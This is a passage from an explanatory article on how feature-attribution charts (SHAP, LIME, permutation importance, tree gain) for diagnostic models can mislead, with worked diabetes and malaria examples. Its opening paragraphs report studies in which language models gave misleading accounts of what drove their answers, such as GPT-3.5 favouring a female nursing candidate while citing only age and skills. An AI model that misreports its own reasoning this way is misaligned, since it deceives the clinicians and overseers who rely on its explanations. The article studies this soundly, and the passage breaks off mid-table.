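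The evidence on diagnosis itself is more recent and harder to interpret. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gave six language models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Each model answered and cited the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of all cited concepts and 19.2% of cited symptoms. In one case, about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when the heart defect was removed but not when the facial features were.

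Bolla and colleagues interpret the low figure as a sign that many cited concepts are rationalisations after the fact. Part of it could instead be due to redundancy among concepts the model did use. In the fever-and-rash table, where either symptom is enough for a diagnosis, removing one changes nothing, although SHAP correctly gives each a bar of +0.4. Exam cases often contain several findings that point to the same disease, which could also explain why the removals changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%), a result that Bolla and colleagues attribute to shortcuts. Removing a concept may also lower the probability of a diagnosis without changing which one comes first, and the test would not detect that.

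Chance may shift the figure in the opposite direction. When the researchers repeated unchanged questions, the models gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the removed concept. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model can answer from what it learned in training instead of from the case description, and that it may respond oddly to a text with unnatural gaps.

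*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems. A second language model rewrites the question to change the value of one concept or remove it, while keeping the wording natural. The measured effect of the concept is the average shift in the probabilities of all the possible answers, so a change counts even if the top answer stays the same. The stated effect is the proportion of explanations that present the concept as an influence on the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in a question.

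Matton and colleagues illustrate the danger with GPT-3.5, which compared a male and a female candidate for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman in 70%. In its explanations it cited age, skills and character but never gender. On medical questions, they found cases in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their answers. Their method still changes one concept at a time, so, like the removal test, it can underrate a finding that another finding duplicates.

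## What do the bars mean when they summarise many patients?

Papers on diagnostic models often include a single global chart instead of one chart per patient. There are three common ways to calculate its bars, and they can rank the same features differently because they measure different things.

### Three ways to compute a global bar

The mean absolute SHAP value combines the local charts. The analyst computes every patient's SHAP bars, drops the signs and averages the lengths. *midr* (2025), a paper on interpreting black-box models, gives the formula:

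Φⱼ = (1/n) × the sum of |φᵢⱼ| over all patients i

Here φᵢⱼ is the bar of feature j for patient i, and n is the number of patients. The result measures how far a feature typically moves the model's score. The formula has to drop the signs because the bars start from the average. In the diabetes test, each feature's positive and negative bars cancel exactly, so a signed average would be zero for both features.

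Permutation importance, the shuffling test described earlier, instead measures loss of accuracy. Each bar is that loss averaged over several shuffles, and it shows how much this particular model depends on the feature.

Tree gain applies only to models built from decision trees. Each split in a tree divides a group of patients in two, and during training the software records how much purer the two smaller groups are than the original. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of patients with the disease. A feature's gain is the sum of the reductions in impurity from all splits that use it, with each split weighted by the share of patients who reach it. Gain therefore measures how much the feature helped to separate the sick from the healthy during training.

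We can calculate all three for the diabetes test. Before any split, 15% of patients have diabetes, so the impurity is 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255. Making the first split at a glucose of 130 lowers it to 0.108, a gain of 0.147. Making the first split on breakfast gains nothing, because 15% of patients have diabetes on both sides of any cut. The table also shows the accuracy lost when a feature is removed and the model is refitted, calculated from the error rates given earlier.

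| Measure | Glucose | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value (log-odds) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Loss of accuracy after shuffling | 26.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Loss of accuracy after removal and refitting | 13.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Gain at the first split | 0.147 | 0 |

Glucose ranks first in every row, but its lead over breakfast ranges from a factor of two to infinity. Splitting on breakfast can add some gain after glucose has divided the patients, so the breakfast bar depends on the tree's depth. Shuffling glucose also reduces accuracy about twice as much as removing it. With shuffled glucose readings, the classifier misdiagnoses 28% of patients, compared with 15% for a rule that declares everyone healthy, because it still relies on values that now belong to other patients.

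### A malaria classifier

Al Kafi, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EMFE*, trained a random forest to detect malaria parasites in single red blood cells. The forest uses five measurements from a microscope image of each stained cell. One is spot saturation, the depth of colour in the largest dark spot. The forest was 94.3% accurate on 5,643 cells from 40 patients kept out of training. The researchers then shuffled each measurement 30 times. In a separate test, they removed each measurement and retrained the forest.

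| Measurement | Loss of accuracy, shuffled | Loss of accuracy, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spot saturation | 0.2670 | 0.0263 |
| Total spot area | 0.0341 | 0.0055 |
| Area of the largest spot | 0.0301 | 0.0012 |
| Number of spots | 0.0098 | 0.0043 |
| Variation in brightness | 0.0021 | −0.0005 |

The shuffling bar for saturation is 7.8 times as long as the next longest bar. Random variation between shuffles cannot explain this difference, because the standard deviation over the 30 repeats was only 0.0056 for saturation and 0.0025 for total spot area. This forest therefore relies on saturation far more than on any other single measurement.

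It does not show that saturation carries eight times as much information about malaria. A forest retrained without saturation was still 92.0% accurate, so the other four measurements can replace most of what saturation contributes. The two tests used different splits of the data, but that is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between 0.267 and 0.026.

Saturation ranks first in shuffling, removal and a comparison of correctly and wrongly classified cells, which Al Kafi and colleagues take as evidence of a genuine property of the data. The agreement makes an artefact of one method less likely. But all three analyses use the same public collection of images, and the 30 repeats reshuffle the same cells from the same 40 patients. When the researchers reduced the contrast of the images by 30%, accuracy fell to 51.5%, so a laboratory with paler slides might get quite different bars.

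### What averaging hides

A global chart can make a test look unimportant even when it is decisive for a few patients. Suppose a test is positive in 1 patient in 100, and a positive result adds 5 to the log-odds. The test adds 0.05 on average, so the bar is +4.95 for a patient with a positive result and −0.05 for everyone else. The mean absolute value is 0.01 × 4.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.1, and half of that comes from the 99 in 100 patients whose log-odds the test barely changes.

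A factor that shifts every patient's log-odds by 0.3, up or down, gets a bar three times as long as the test's. But that factor can raise a probability of 10% only to 13%, while a positive test result, which adds 5 to the log-odds, raises it to 94%. A designer who keeps only the longest bars would drop the test that settles the diagnosis for the few patients who test positive.

*Explainable AI for Trees* says this merges the size of an effect with how common it is, and recommends a beeswarm plot instead. Each feature gets a row with one dot per patient, placed by that patient's SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. In a model of the risk of death, fitted to data on 14,407 people, many medical tests had a long tail of dots to the right, representing the few people for whom an abnormal result sharply raised the predicted risk.

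The colours also show the direction, which is lost when the bars use mean absolute values. In the diabetes test, a high glucose raises the score and a large breakfast lowers it, but both global bars point the same way. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that the usual global SHAP report still ranks features by size, without a statistical summary of direction, uncertainty or stability.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods to predict leprosy misdiagnosis in Yunnan Province*, modelled which of 486 leprosy patients had previously been misdiagnosed. Ethnicity had the longest bar (0.114), followed by how the case was detected (0.087). The ethnicity bar cannot show which groups the model rates as higher risk. In the patients' records, 43.5% of Han patients and 24.2% of Miao patients had been misdiagnosed. The abstract also names gender and the level of a liver enzyme among the key predictors,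 although both have bars below 0.05. Its list seems to draw on the beeswarm plot and single-patient charts printed beside the bars.

A poor model can have bars as long as a good one's, because the mean absolute SHAP value is calculated from the model's scores, not the true diagnoses. When the leprosy model scored pairs of test patients, one misdiagnosed and one correctly diagnosed, it gave the misdiagnosed patient the higher score only 68% of the time. On the scale that Guo and colleagues cite, anything below 70% is poor.

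The bars also depend on which patients the chart includes. Suppose a hospital draws the diabetes chart from equal numbers of people with and without the disease. The coefficients stay at 0.4 and −0.16, and the breakfast bar stays at 3.2, but glucose now varies more within the group, so its mean absolute bar grows from 6.2 to 8.4. The same model can therefore have different global bars in a screening programme and in a specialist clinic, so a caption should describe the group.

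### Two laboratory values that measure the same thing

Global charts become harder to read when two features are nearly identical. Suppose the laboratory reports the same glucose reading twice, and the classifier gives each copy a coefficient of 0.2 instead of giving one copy 0.4. Every patient's score stays the same, but each copy now has a mean absolute bar of 3.1, so breakfast, at 3.2, moves to the top of the chart.

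Permutation importance shrinks too, because when the analyst shuffles one copy, the other still carries the correct reading. How much the intact copy helps depends on how the model divides the weight between the two, and the table assumes an equal split. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), which uses these measures in insurance, gives the usual warning that highly correlated features can mask each other's contribution.

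| Copies of the glucose reading | Loss after shuffling one | Loss after removing one and refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 points | 13.5 points |
| 2 | 11.9 points | 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 0 |

With ten copies, shuffling any one causes little loss, so a reader would conclude that glucose is unimportant. With two copies, the loss is less than half the original figure but still larger than the 8.0 points for breakfast. Shuffling therefore doesn't make both members of a pair look worthless in this model, though removal does. If the model had put the whole coefficient on one copy, the loss would be 26.8 points from shuffling that copy and zero from shuffling the other, with the same predictions for real patients.

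Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, found the same difference in simulated data. In one simulation, the outcome depended on both members of each of several pairs of highly correlated features. Shuffling rated both members as important, while removal rated neither as important. The paper also shows why tree gain is unreliable here. If two features are identical, splitting on either gives the same gain, so different trees in a forest may use different ones. Both features then get a positive bar, and the division between them depends on how the software breaks ties.

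An analyst who knows which features belong together can avoid the problem by grouping them. Shuffling both glucose columns in the same order restores the loss of 26.8 points, and adding each patient's two SHAP bars before dropping the signs restores the mean of 6.2.

### Patients who could not exist

Shuffling can also produce impossible combinations of measurements. In the malaria data, the area of a cell's largest spot can never exceed the total area of all its spots. Among correctly classified cells, the largest spot averages 171 pixels in parasitised cells, while the total area averages only 71 pixels in uninfected ones. Shuffling the largest-spot area will therefore often give an uninfected cell a largest spot bigger than all its spots together. The forest was not trained on any such cells, so its output for them is arbitrary, and the bar includes the resulting errors.

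*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes this objection in its title, and its subtitle adds that measuring importance "Requires at least One More Model". The extra model is needed to tell which values are plausible for a given patient. The paper also shows that, for weighted sums fitted by least squares, the expected rise in squared error after shuffling a feature is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. Such a model behaves predictably for impossible patients, so shuffling just recovers the normalised coefficient, but the danger is greater for forests and neural networks.

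Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that extrapolation errors affect all non-trivial measures of this kind, and propose alternatives. One, conditional model reliance, replaces a feature's values only with values that fit the patient's other features. Another uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve the correlations among them but carry no additional information about the outcome. In the malaria example, a replacement value for the largest spot would have to fit within the total area.

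These conditional variants avoid creating impossible patients, but they measure only what a feature adds to the others, and a near-duplicate adds almost nothing. If the analyst replaces one of two near-duplicate glucose readings with a value that fits the other, the new value is practically the same as the original, so the model's performance barely drops. Both readings can therefore look useless in the chart, even if the model depends heavily on glucose.

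### Which kind of irrelevance does a short bar show?

Raskutti and colleagues clarify these disagreements by defining several ways a feature can be irrelevant, which they call null importance. The table applies five of these definitions to the diabetes test.

| Kind of irrelevance | Definition | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The feature is independent of the disease | Irrelevant | Relevant |
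| Conditional | It adds no information once all other features are known | Relevant | Relevant |
| Risk-based | The best model without it predicts equally well | Relevant | Relevant |
| Functional | Changing it never changes the model's output | Relevant | Relevant |
| Causal | Setting it from outside does not change the disease | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Removing a feature and refitting the model tests risk-based irrelevance directly, but the result depends on the type of model. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, the outcome is the square of one feature, and a second feature equals that square. The second feature adds no information to the first, but a model that uses a plain weighted sum predicts worse without it because such a model cannot square the first.

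Shuffling is harder to classify because Raskutti and colleagues list it among measures of predictive risk, but in their simulations they treat it as a measure of the model's functional behaviour. There it picked out the same features as other functional measures. A feature that the model ignores always gets a bar of zero, but a feature that the model uses might get one too. For example, it might move probabilities from 60% to 70% without changing any diagnosis, which leaves accuracy the same. Conditional shuffling and knockoffs are meant to test for conditional irrelevance.

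For SHAP, the meaning of a bar depends on which quantity the method divides among the features. When it divides the model's output and fills in unknown features with values from the whole group, a feature that the model ignores gets zero, so the mean absolute bar relates to whether the model uses the feature. Other methods divide the model's predictive success. *qshap* (2026), for example, divides R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains, and computes the result exactly for boosted trees. It distinguishes this from averaged SHAP values, which do not generally add up to a measure of fit.

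Dividing predictive success among features does not test risk-based irrelevance either, because a feature can get a positive Shapley bar even when a model could drop it without predicting any worse. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which one feature influences a second, the second a third, and the third the outcome. Once the third is known, the first adds nothing, but it still gets a positive bar because the average includes orders in which it comes before the other two.

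Tree gain mixes the feature's own association with the disease, its association given earlier splits, and the details of the algorithm, so it does not correspond to any single kind of irrelevance. None of the three common charts tests causal irrelevance. Glucose has the longest bar in all three, although it has no effect on diabetes in Martin and Haufe's equation.

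## Why can two charts of the same patient disagree?

Two analysts can correctly explain the same score for the same patient and still draw different bars, often because they have answered different questions without noticing. This can happen even with the diabetes classifier, which only adds up two features. The example is again the patient with a glucose of 150 after a breakfast of 100.

### Two Shapley charts for one patient

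As explained earlier, marginal SHAP fills in unknown features from the whole reference group, and conditional SHAP only from people who match the patient on the known ones. For this patient, the expected log-odds are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.33 | −7.33 |
| Breakfast only | −13.73 | −7.33 |
| Glucose only | 6.67 | 5.84 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The largest difference is in the row for breakfast. Marginal SHAP combines a breakfast of 100 with glucose readings from the whole population, which average 115, a low reading for someone who has eaten so much. The expected score therefore drops to −13.73. Conditional SHAP uses only people who ate 100. Their glucose averages 131, and in the classifier the higher glucose exactly offsets the larger breakfast. The expected score stays at −7.33, as it should if breakfast alone carries no information about diabetes.

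If only glucose is known, conditional SHAP uses the average breakfast of people with a glucose reading of 150. About 92% of them have diabetes and ate 61 on average, while the other 8% are healthy and ate 111 on average. Their overall average is 65.2, which gives a score of 0.4 × 150 − 0.16 × 65.2 − 43.73 = 5.84. Marginal SHAP instead uses the population's average breakfast, which is 60.

Averaging over the two orders of revealing the features gives the conditional bars:

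- Glucose: ½ × (5.84 + 7.33) + ½ × (0.27 + 7.33) = +10.4
- Breakfast: ½ × (−7.33 + 7.33) + ½ × (0.27 − 5.84) = −2.8

```
                           lowers the score | raises the score
Marginal      Glucose                       |██████████████ +14.0
              Breakfast         −6.4 ██████|
Conditional   Glucose                       |██████████ +10.4
              Breakfast            −2.8 ███|
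```

Both pairs of bars add up to 7.6, the difference between the baseline and the patient's score. A reader therefore cannot tell from the sum which method the analyst used.

### True to the model or true to the data?

*Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) explains what each version measures. A marginal bar starts with a random person from the cohort, a random selection of whose features are overwritten with the patient's values. The bar is the average change in the prediction when the feature of interest is overwritten too. A conditional bar starts with everyone who shares a random selection of the patient's features. The bar is the average difference in the prediction between that group and the people in it who also share the feature of interest.

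Researchers often call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". The main argument for marginal values is that a feature the model ignores always gets a bar of zero. Ter-Minassian and colleagues illustrate this with a model for managing a disease that looks only at whether the patient is male. The records also state whether the patient is eligible for surgery, which is more common among men. Suppose half of all patients are male, and 80% of the men and 40% of the women are eligible. For an eligible man, the bars are:

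| | Male | Eligible for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | +0.42 | +0.08 |

The conditional chart assigns credit to eligibility because eligible patients are more often men. This would make the model look fairer than it is to someone checking for discrimination.

The argument for conditional values is that they never rely on the model's output for implausible patients, such as one with an adult's height and a newborn's weight. They are also harder to manipulate. Ter-Minassian and colleagues cite work by Frye and others showing that a developer can rewrite an unfair model to use features correlated with a protected one without changing its predictions for real patients. This can completely change the marginal bars, but the conditional bars change little.

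However, both labels overstate what the bars show. In another example from the same paper, a model of cardiovascular disease adds a cholesterol measure to fasting blood sugar, with equal weights. The patient's value is zero for both, but the population average is 0.5 for cholesterol and 1.5 for blood sugar, so the marginal bars are −0.5 and −1.5. The bars differ only because the population averages differ. A marginal bar of zero also does not prove that the model is fair. If a model multiplies "male" by "eligible" and the cohort contains only men, the bar for gender is zero, although the model would treat a woman differently. Conditional values explain the model's output, so they are not true to the data if the model has learned the data badly.

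Ter-Minassian and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are not inherently unfit for medicine, but that the analyst should choose the version to suit the clinical question. They favour marginal values for checking whether a model uses a protected feature directly, and causal values for justifying a decision to a clinician when enough is known about the causes.

For the diabetes patient, the doctor may want a number that neither breakfast bar shows. Learning about breakfast has an effect of 0 before the glucose reading is known and −5.6 afterwards, and the conditional bar shows the average, −2.8. For a doctor who is already looking at the glucose reading, the effect is −5.6.

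### Compared with whom?

Changing the reference group can alter the chart even more than switching from marginal to conditional values. The table shows marginal bars for the same patient and classifier with four reference groups.

| Reference group | Baseline | Glucose | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −7.33 | +14.0 | −6.4 |
| People who ate nothing | −7.33 | +23.6 | −16.0 |
| People who also ate 100 | −7.33 | +7.6 | 0 |
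| People with diabetes | 6.27 | +0.4 | −6.4 |

Each row leads to the same score of 0.27. The patient's breakfast contributes nothing to the difference in score when he is compared with people who ate the same breakfast, but it accounts for nearly all of the difference when he is compared with people who have diabetes, because his breakfast was large and his glucose is ordinary for that group. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a reader who expects one and gets the other will misread the chart. Software often uses the training data as the default comparison group, and that data may come from a different hospital or include an unusual proportion of sick patients.

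### Probability or log-odds?

Combining the two scales with the two versions of SHAP gives the diabetes patient four correct charts, all with the whole population as the reference group:

| | Log-odds (glucose, breakfast) | Probability (glucose, breakfast) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +14.0, −6.4 | +0.64, −0.22 |
| Conditional | +10.4, −2.8 | +0.59, −0.18 |

The glucose bar is between 2.2 and 3.7 times as long as the breakfast bar, depending on the chart. Martin and Haufe define Shapley values as conditional and on the probability scale, as in the lower right cell. In that version, the expected scores are the best possible estimates from the known features: 15% with nothing known, 15% with breakfast, 92% with glucose and 57% with both.

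This meaning is lost in log-odds. An average log-odds of 5.84 corresponds to a probability of 99.7%, not the average probability of 92%, because an average of log-odds is not the log-odds of an average. People often interpret conditional values as the change in the prediction when a developer retrains the model with an extra feature. Ter-Minassian and colleagues note that this interpretation holds only for certain models. In the diabetes test it holds for probabilities but not for log-odds, where retraining would give bars of +3.1 and −1.1 instead of +10.4 and −2.8.

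### LIME's neighbourhood and random sampling

LIME's bars depend on how much weight it gives to variants that differ from the patient. The earlier fever-and-rash calculation halved a variant's weight for each symptom removed. Other choices give different bars:

| Weight multiplied by, for each symptom removed | Fever | Rash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all variants count equally) | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.53 | +0.53 |
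| 0.1 | +0.73 | +0.73 |

A very narrow neighbourhood brings both bars close to +0.8, which is the effect of removing one symptom from this patient. A wide neighbourhood includes variants with only one symptom or neither, where removing a symptom often changes nothing. No width is correct in general, since the user has to decide which patients count as similar.

The variants are also random, so two runs with identical settings can differ. If LIME draws 100 variants in this example and halves a variant's weight for each missing symptom, each bar varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.04. With 5,000 variants, the standard deviation falls to about 0.005, but if two features are equally important, which bar is slightly longer still depends on chance. A chart sorted by bar length could therefore show fever first on one day and rash first on the next.

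Two charts labelled "LIME" may use different kinds of variant. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) added a little random noise to every feature instead of switching components on and off, and used 100 samples. For the diabetes classifier in log-odds, neither the width of the neighbourhood nor the sampling matters, because a weighted sum fits the classifier perfectly in any neighbourhood.

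### Equally accurate models with different bars

Retraining the model can also change the bars, even if every patient's prediction stays the same. For example, the original classifier might put the whole coefficient on the first copy of the duplicated glucose reading described earlier, while the retrained version might put it on the second.

| Chart | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
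| Marginal, first version | +14.0 | 0 | −6.4 |
| Marginal, second version | 0 | +14.0 | −6.4 |
| Conditional, either version | +5.7 | +5.7 | −3.7 |

The marginal bars correctly show which column each version uses, so they change when the version changes. The conditional bars are the same for both versions, because knowing one copy means knowing the other, so they don't show which column the software reads. Duplicating the glucose column also lengthens the conditional breakfast bar from −2.8 to −3.7, although nothing about breakfast has changed. This happens because glucose is more likely to come before breakfast in a random order when there are two copies of it, and breakfast counts only when glucose is already known.

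*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this trade-off for feature rankings. When two features are correlated, one model may rely more on the first while an equally good model relies more on the second, which the paper calls the Rashomon property. A faithful ranking matches the model in use, a stable ranking is the same for all equally good models, and a complete ranking always puts one feature of a pair above the other. No ranking can be all three when the models disagree, because a faithful and complete ranking has to change between them and so is not stable. The paper proves this in four lines and checks the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

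How much the bars of two correlated features differ depends on the type of model. The Lasso can keep one feature and drop the other, which makes the ratio of their bars infinite. For boosted trees, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 would make one bar about five times as long as the other. The paper also gives an empirically corrected version of the formula. In a random forest, the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows, because different trees split on different features and the forest averages their results. Grouping correlated features into one bar avoids the problem because the chart no longer ranks them against each other.

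### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this question in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said that bar lengths from different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

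The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Four compare only the longest bars, for example the top five:

- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two charts have in common.
- Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position.
- Sign agreement requires the same direction instead.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of any features the user selects.

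Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. On a neural network that predicted a risk score for defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to put the features in the opposite order to the other. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into larger regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

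These differences probably don't come from too little random sampling, because the researchers ran the sampling methods until the bars stabilized or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. A plain gradient measures how fast the score changes with a feature, which in a weighted sum is the coefficient. Integrated Gradients moves from a reference input to the actual one in small steps and adds up the changes, which gives a contribution. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. For the diabetes patient, a chart of coefficients and a chart of contributions would differ in the same way, even though both would be correct.

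In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and practitioners pairs of bar charts for the same defendant. In 68% of responses, participants said the charts mostly or completely disagreed. They often chose Kernel SHAP when asked which chart they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. None of the four data sets was medical, so the percentages may not carry over to diagnosis, but medical papers use the same methods.

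### What can nobody infer from the bars?

Choosing a single method and reporting every setting removes the disagreement, but the bars may still not show what the reader wants to know. A doctor might want to know whether a slightly lower glucose reading would have lowered the score. In a weighted sum, it would have if the coefficient for glucose is positive. The table shows three invented models that use only glucose, with a reference group in which everyone has a reading of 90.

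| Glucose | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (reference group) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 140 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 150 (patient) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 160 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SHAP bar for the patient | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A slightly lower reading would reduce the score in model A, raise it in model B and leave it unchanged in model C. The bar is +1 in all three models because it depends only on the patient's score and the average of the reference group.

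Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness requires the bars to add up correctly. Linearity applies when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and requires each feature's bar to be the same as if its function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks linearity when features are correlated (its glucose bar was +10.4 instead of +14.0), but it also fails in the single-feature table.

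The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and some of the reference group lies outside the range of interest.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but weighted sums do not.

Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the bars is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at telling apart any two ways the model might behave near the patient, such as rising or falling with glucose. The sensitivity and specificity that a rule can guarantee for every model in the class, meaning the rates at which it correctly recognises each behaviour, add up to at most 1. The proof uses the same approach as the table, where changing the model farther from the patient can produce any desired bar, whatever the model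 does nearby.

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from the bars of methods that satisfy its two requirements, and SHAP satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

The theorem covers the worst case, so the bars may do better on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tables of data and three image collections, none of them clinical. They trained ten networks per data set and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether they could predict from the bars which way the output would move and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better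 on the tables, but no method did well on images.

This mistake has appeared in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. A Shapley value near zero does not guarantee that a rule has no effect.

Entering a different value and running the model again is a more reliable way to find out what the model would do with that value. Each run tests only one value, so a guarantee over a whole range takes many more runs. In a ten-feature example from Bilodeau and colleagues, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of models that are sensitive to small changes, without false alarms. That many runs is practical for a single patient on a fast model.

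### Can an irrelevant feature have the longest bar?

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang go further and argue that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. They start from a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A set guarantees the prediction if fixing the values of its features keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features have. It is minimal if dropping any feature would lose that guarantee.

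Their main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It returns 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present, and 0 otherwise. For a case with all four features absent, the tree returns 0. Knowing that features 2, 3 and 4 are absent guarantees this result, so feature 1 is irrelevant. With every combination of inputs equally common, the Shapley bars are:

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley bar |
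|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +0.172 |
| 2 | Yes | −0.120 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.120 |
| 4 | Yes | −0.120 |

Feature 1 has the longest bar, though it is irrelevant, because the tree can return 1 only if feature 1 is absent. If nothing else is known, learning that it is absent doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Learning this adds nothing once the other three features are known, but in most of the orders in the Shapley average, feature 1 comes before at least one of them.

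Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a longer bar than a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.9%, a relevant feature had a bar of zero. Across individual inputs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and had the longest bar in about 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings also occur with more features, but leaves their distribution for further research. A trained diagnostic model is not a random choice among all possible functions, so these figures do not show how often the problem affects real charts.

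*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports and rejects the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. It argues that some features that are crucial to a prediction get a bar of zero, and that such a bar would mislead people whatever meaning it was given. Ter-Minassian and colleagues, who defend Shapley values in medicine, accept that a zero bar can conceal effects that cancel out. In their example, a feature raises the output for some patients and lowers it for others, depending on a second feature. Learning the feature's value can raise the expected output when the two features are learned in one order, and lower it by the same amount when they are learned in the other.

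The dispute is also about what "influence" means. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an earlier claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and they regard their tree as a counterexample. But feature 1 influences the tree's output for other inputs. If only feature 2 is present, for example, adding feature 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley rule guarantees a zero only for features that never change the output, so the tree does not break it. The tree does show that a long bar is not evidence that a feature was needed for this patient's result, although many readers would take it that way.

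The critics still use Shapley's averaging rule. *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of work, rejects existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, but proposes a new logic-based definition that keeps Shapley values and is meant to avoid the earlier problems. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) continues to describe the usual use of Shapley values as provably lacking in rigour. The critics' disagreement with SHAP's defenders is therefore largely about what to average, and different choices of what to average also give the diabetes patient more than one correct chart.

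## When does a large weight not mark a cause of the disease?

A feature with a non-zero marginal SHAP bar is a cause of the classifier's output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by separating a patient's true features, such as blood glucose, from the inputs, which are the numbers entered into the software. The two normally agree, but a typing error changes the input without changing the patient. The software calculates the output from the inputs, so the inputs cause the output.

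Janzing and colleagues then ask what the average output would be if someone set a few inputs to fixed values and left the others alone. They write "do" for such an intervention:

E[output | do(inputs in S = x)] = E[f(x, usual values of the other inputs)]

Here f is the classifier, x stands for the patient's values of the features in S, and E is the average over the reference group. The right-hand side is the average that marginal SHAP uses when only the features in S are known. In the diabetes test, the marginal log-odds with only breakfast known were −13.73, which is the average score the classifier would return if someone typed 100 into every patient's breakfast field.

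This calculation uses the classifier and a reference group but no medical knowledge, so it cannot show what causes diabetes. Janzing and colleagues limit their claim to the software and note that the predicted condition may itself cause the features.

Conditional bars can be nonzero for a feature that the model ignores, like eligibility for surgery in the earlier example, so they don't reliably indicate a cause even of the model's output. For this reason, Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal averages to the conditional averages in Lundberg and Lee's original definition.

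### Changing the patient instead of the input

The diabetes patient with a glucose of 150 after a breakfast of 100 has a log-odds of 0.27. The table shows how his score changes after someone types in a different value and after three changes to the patient himself. The figures follow from Martin and Haufe's equation and the classifier derived from it.

| Change | Glucose | Breakfast | Log-odds | Diabetes |
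|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 100 | 0.27 | – |
| Someone enters 0 for breakfast | 150 | 0 | 16.27 | Unchanged |
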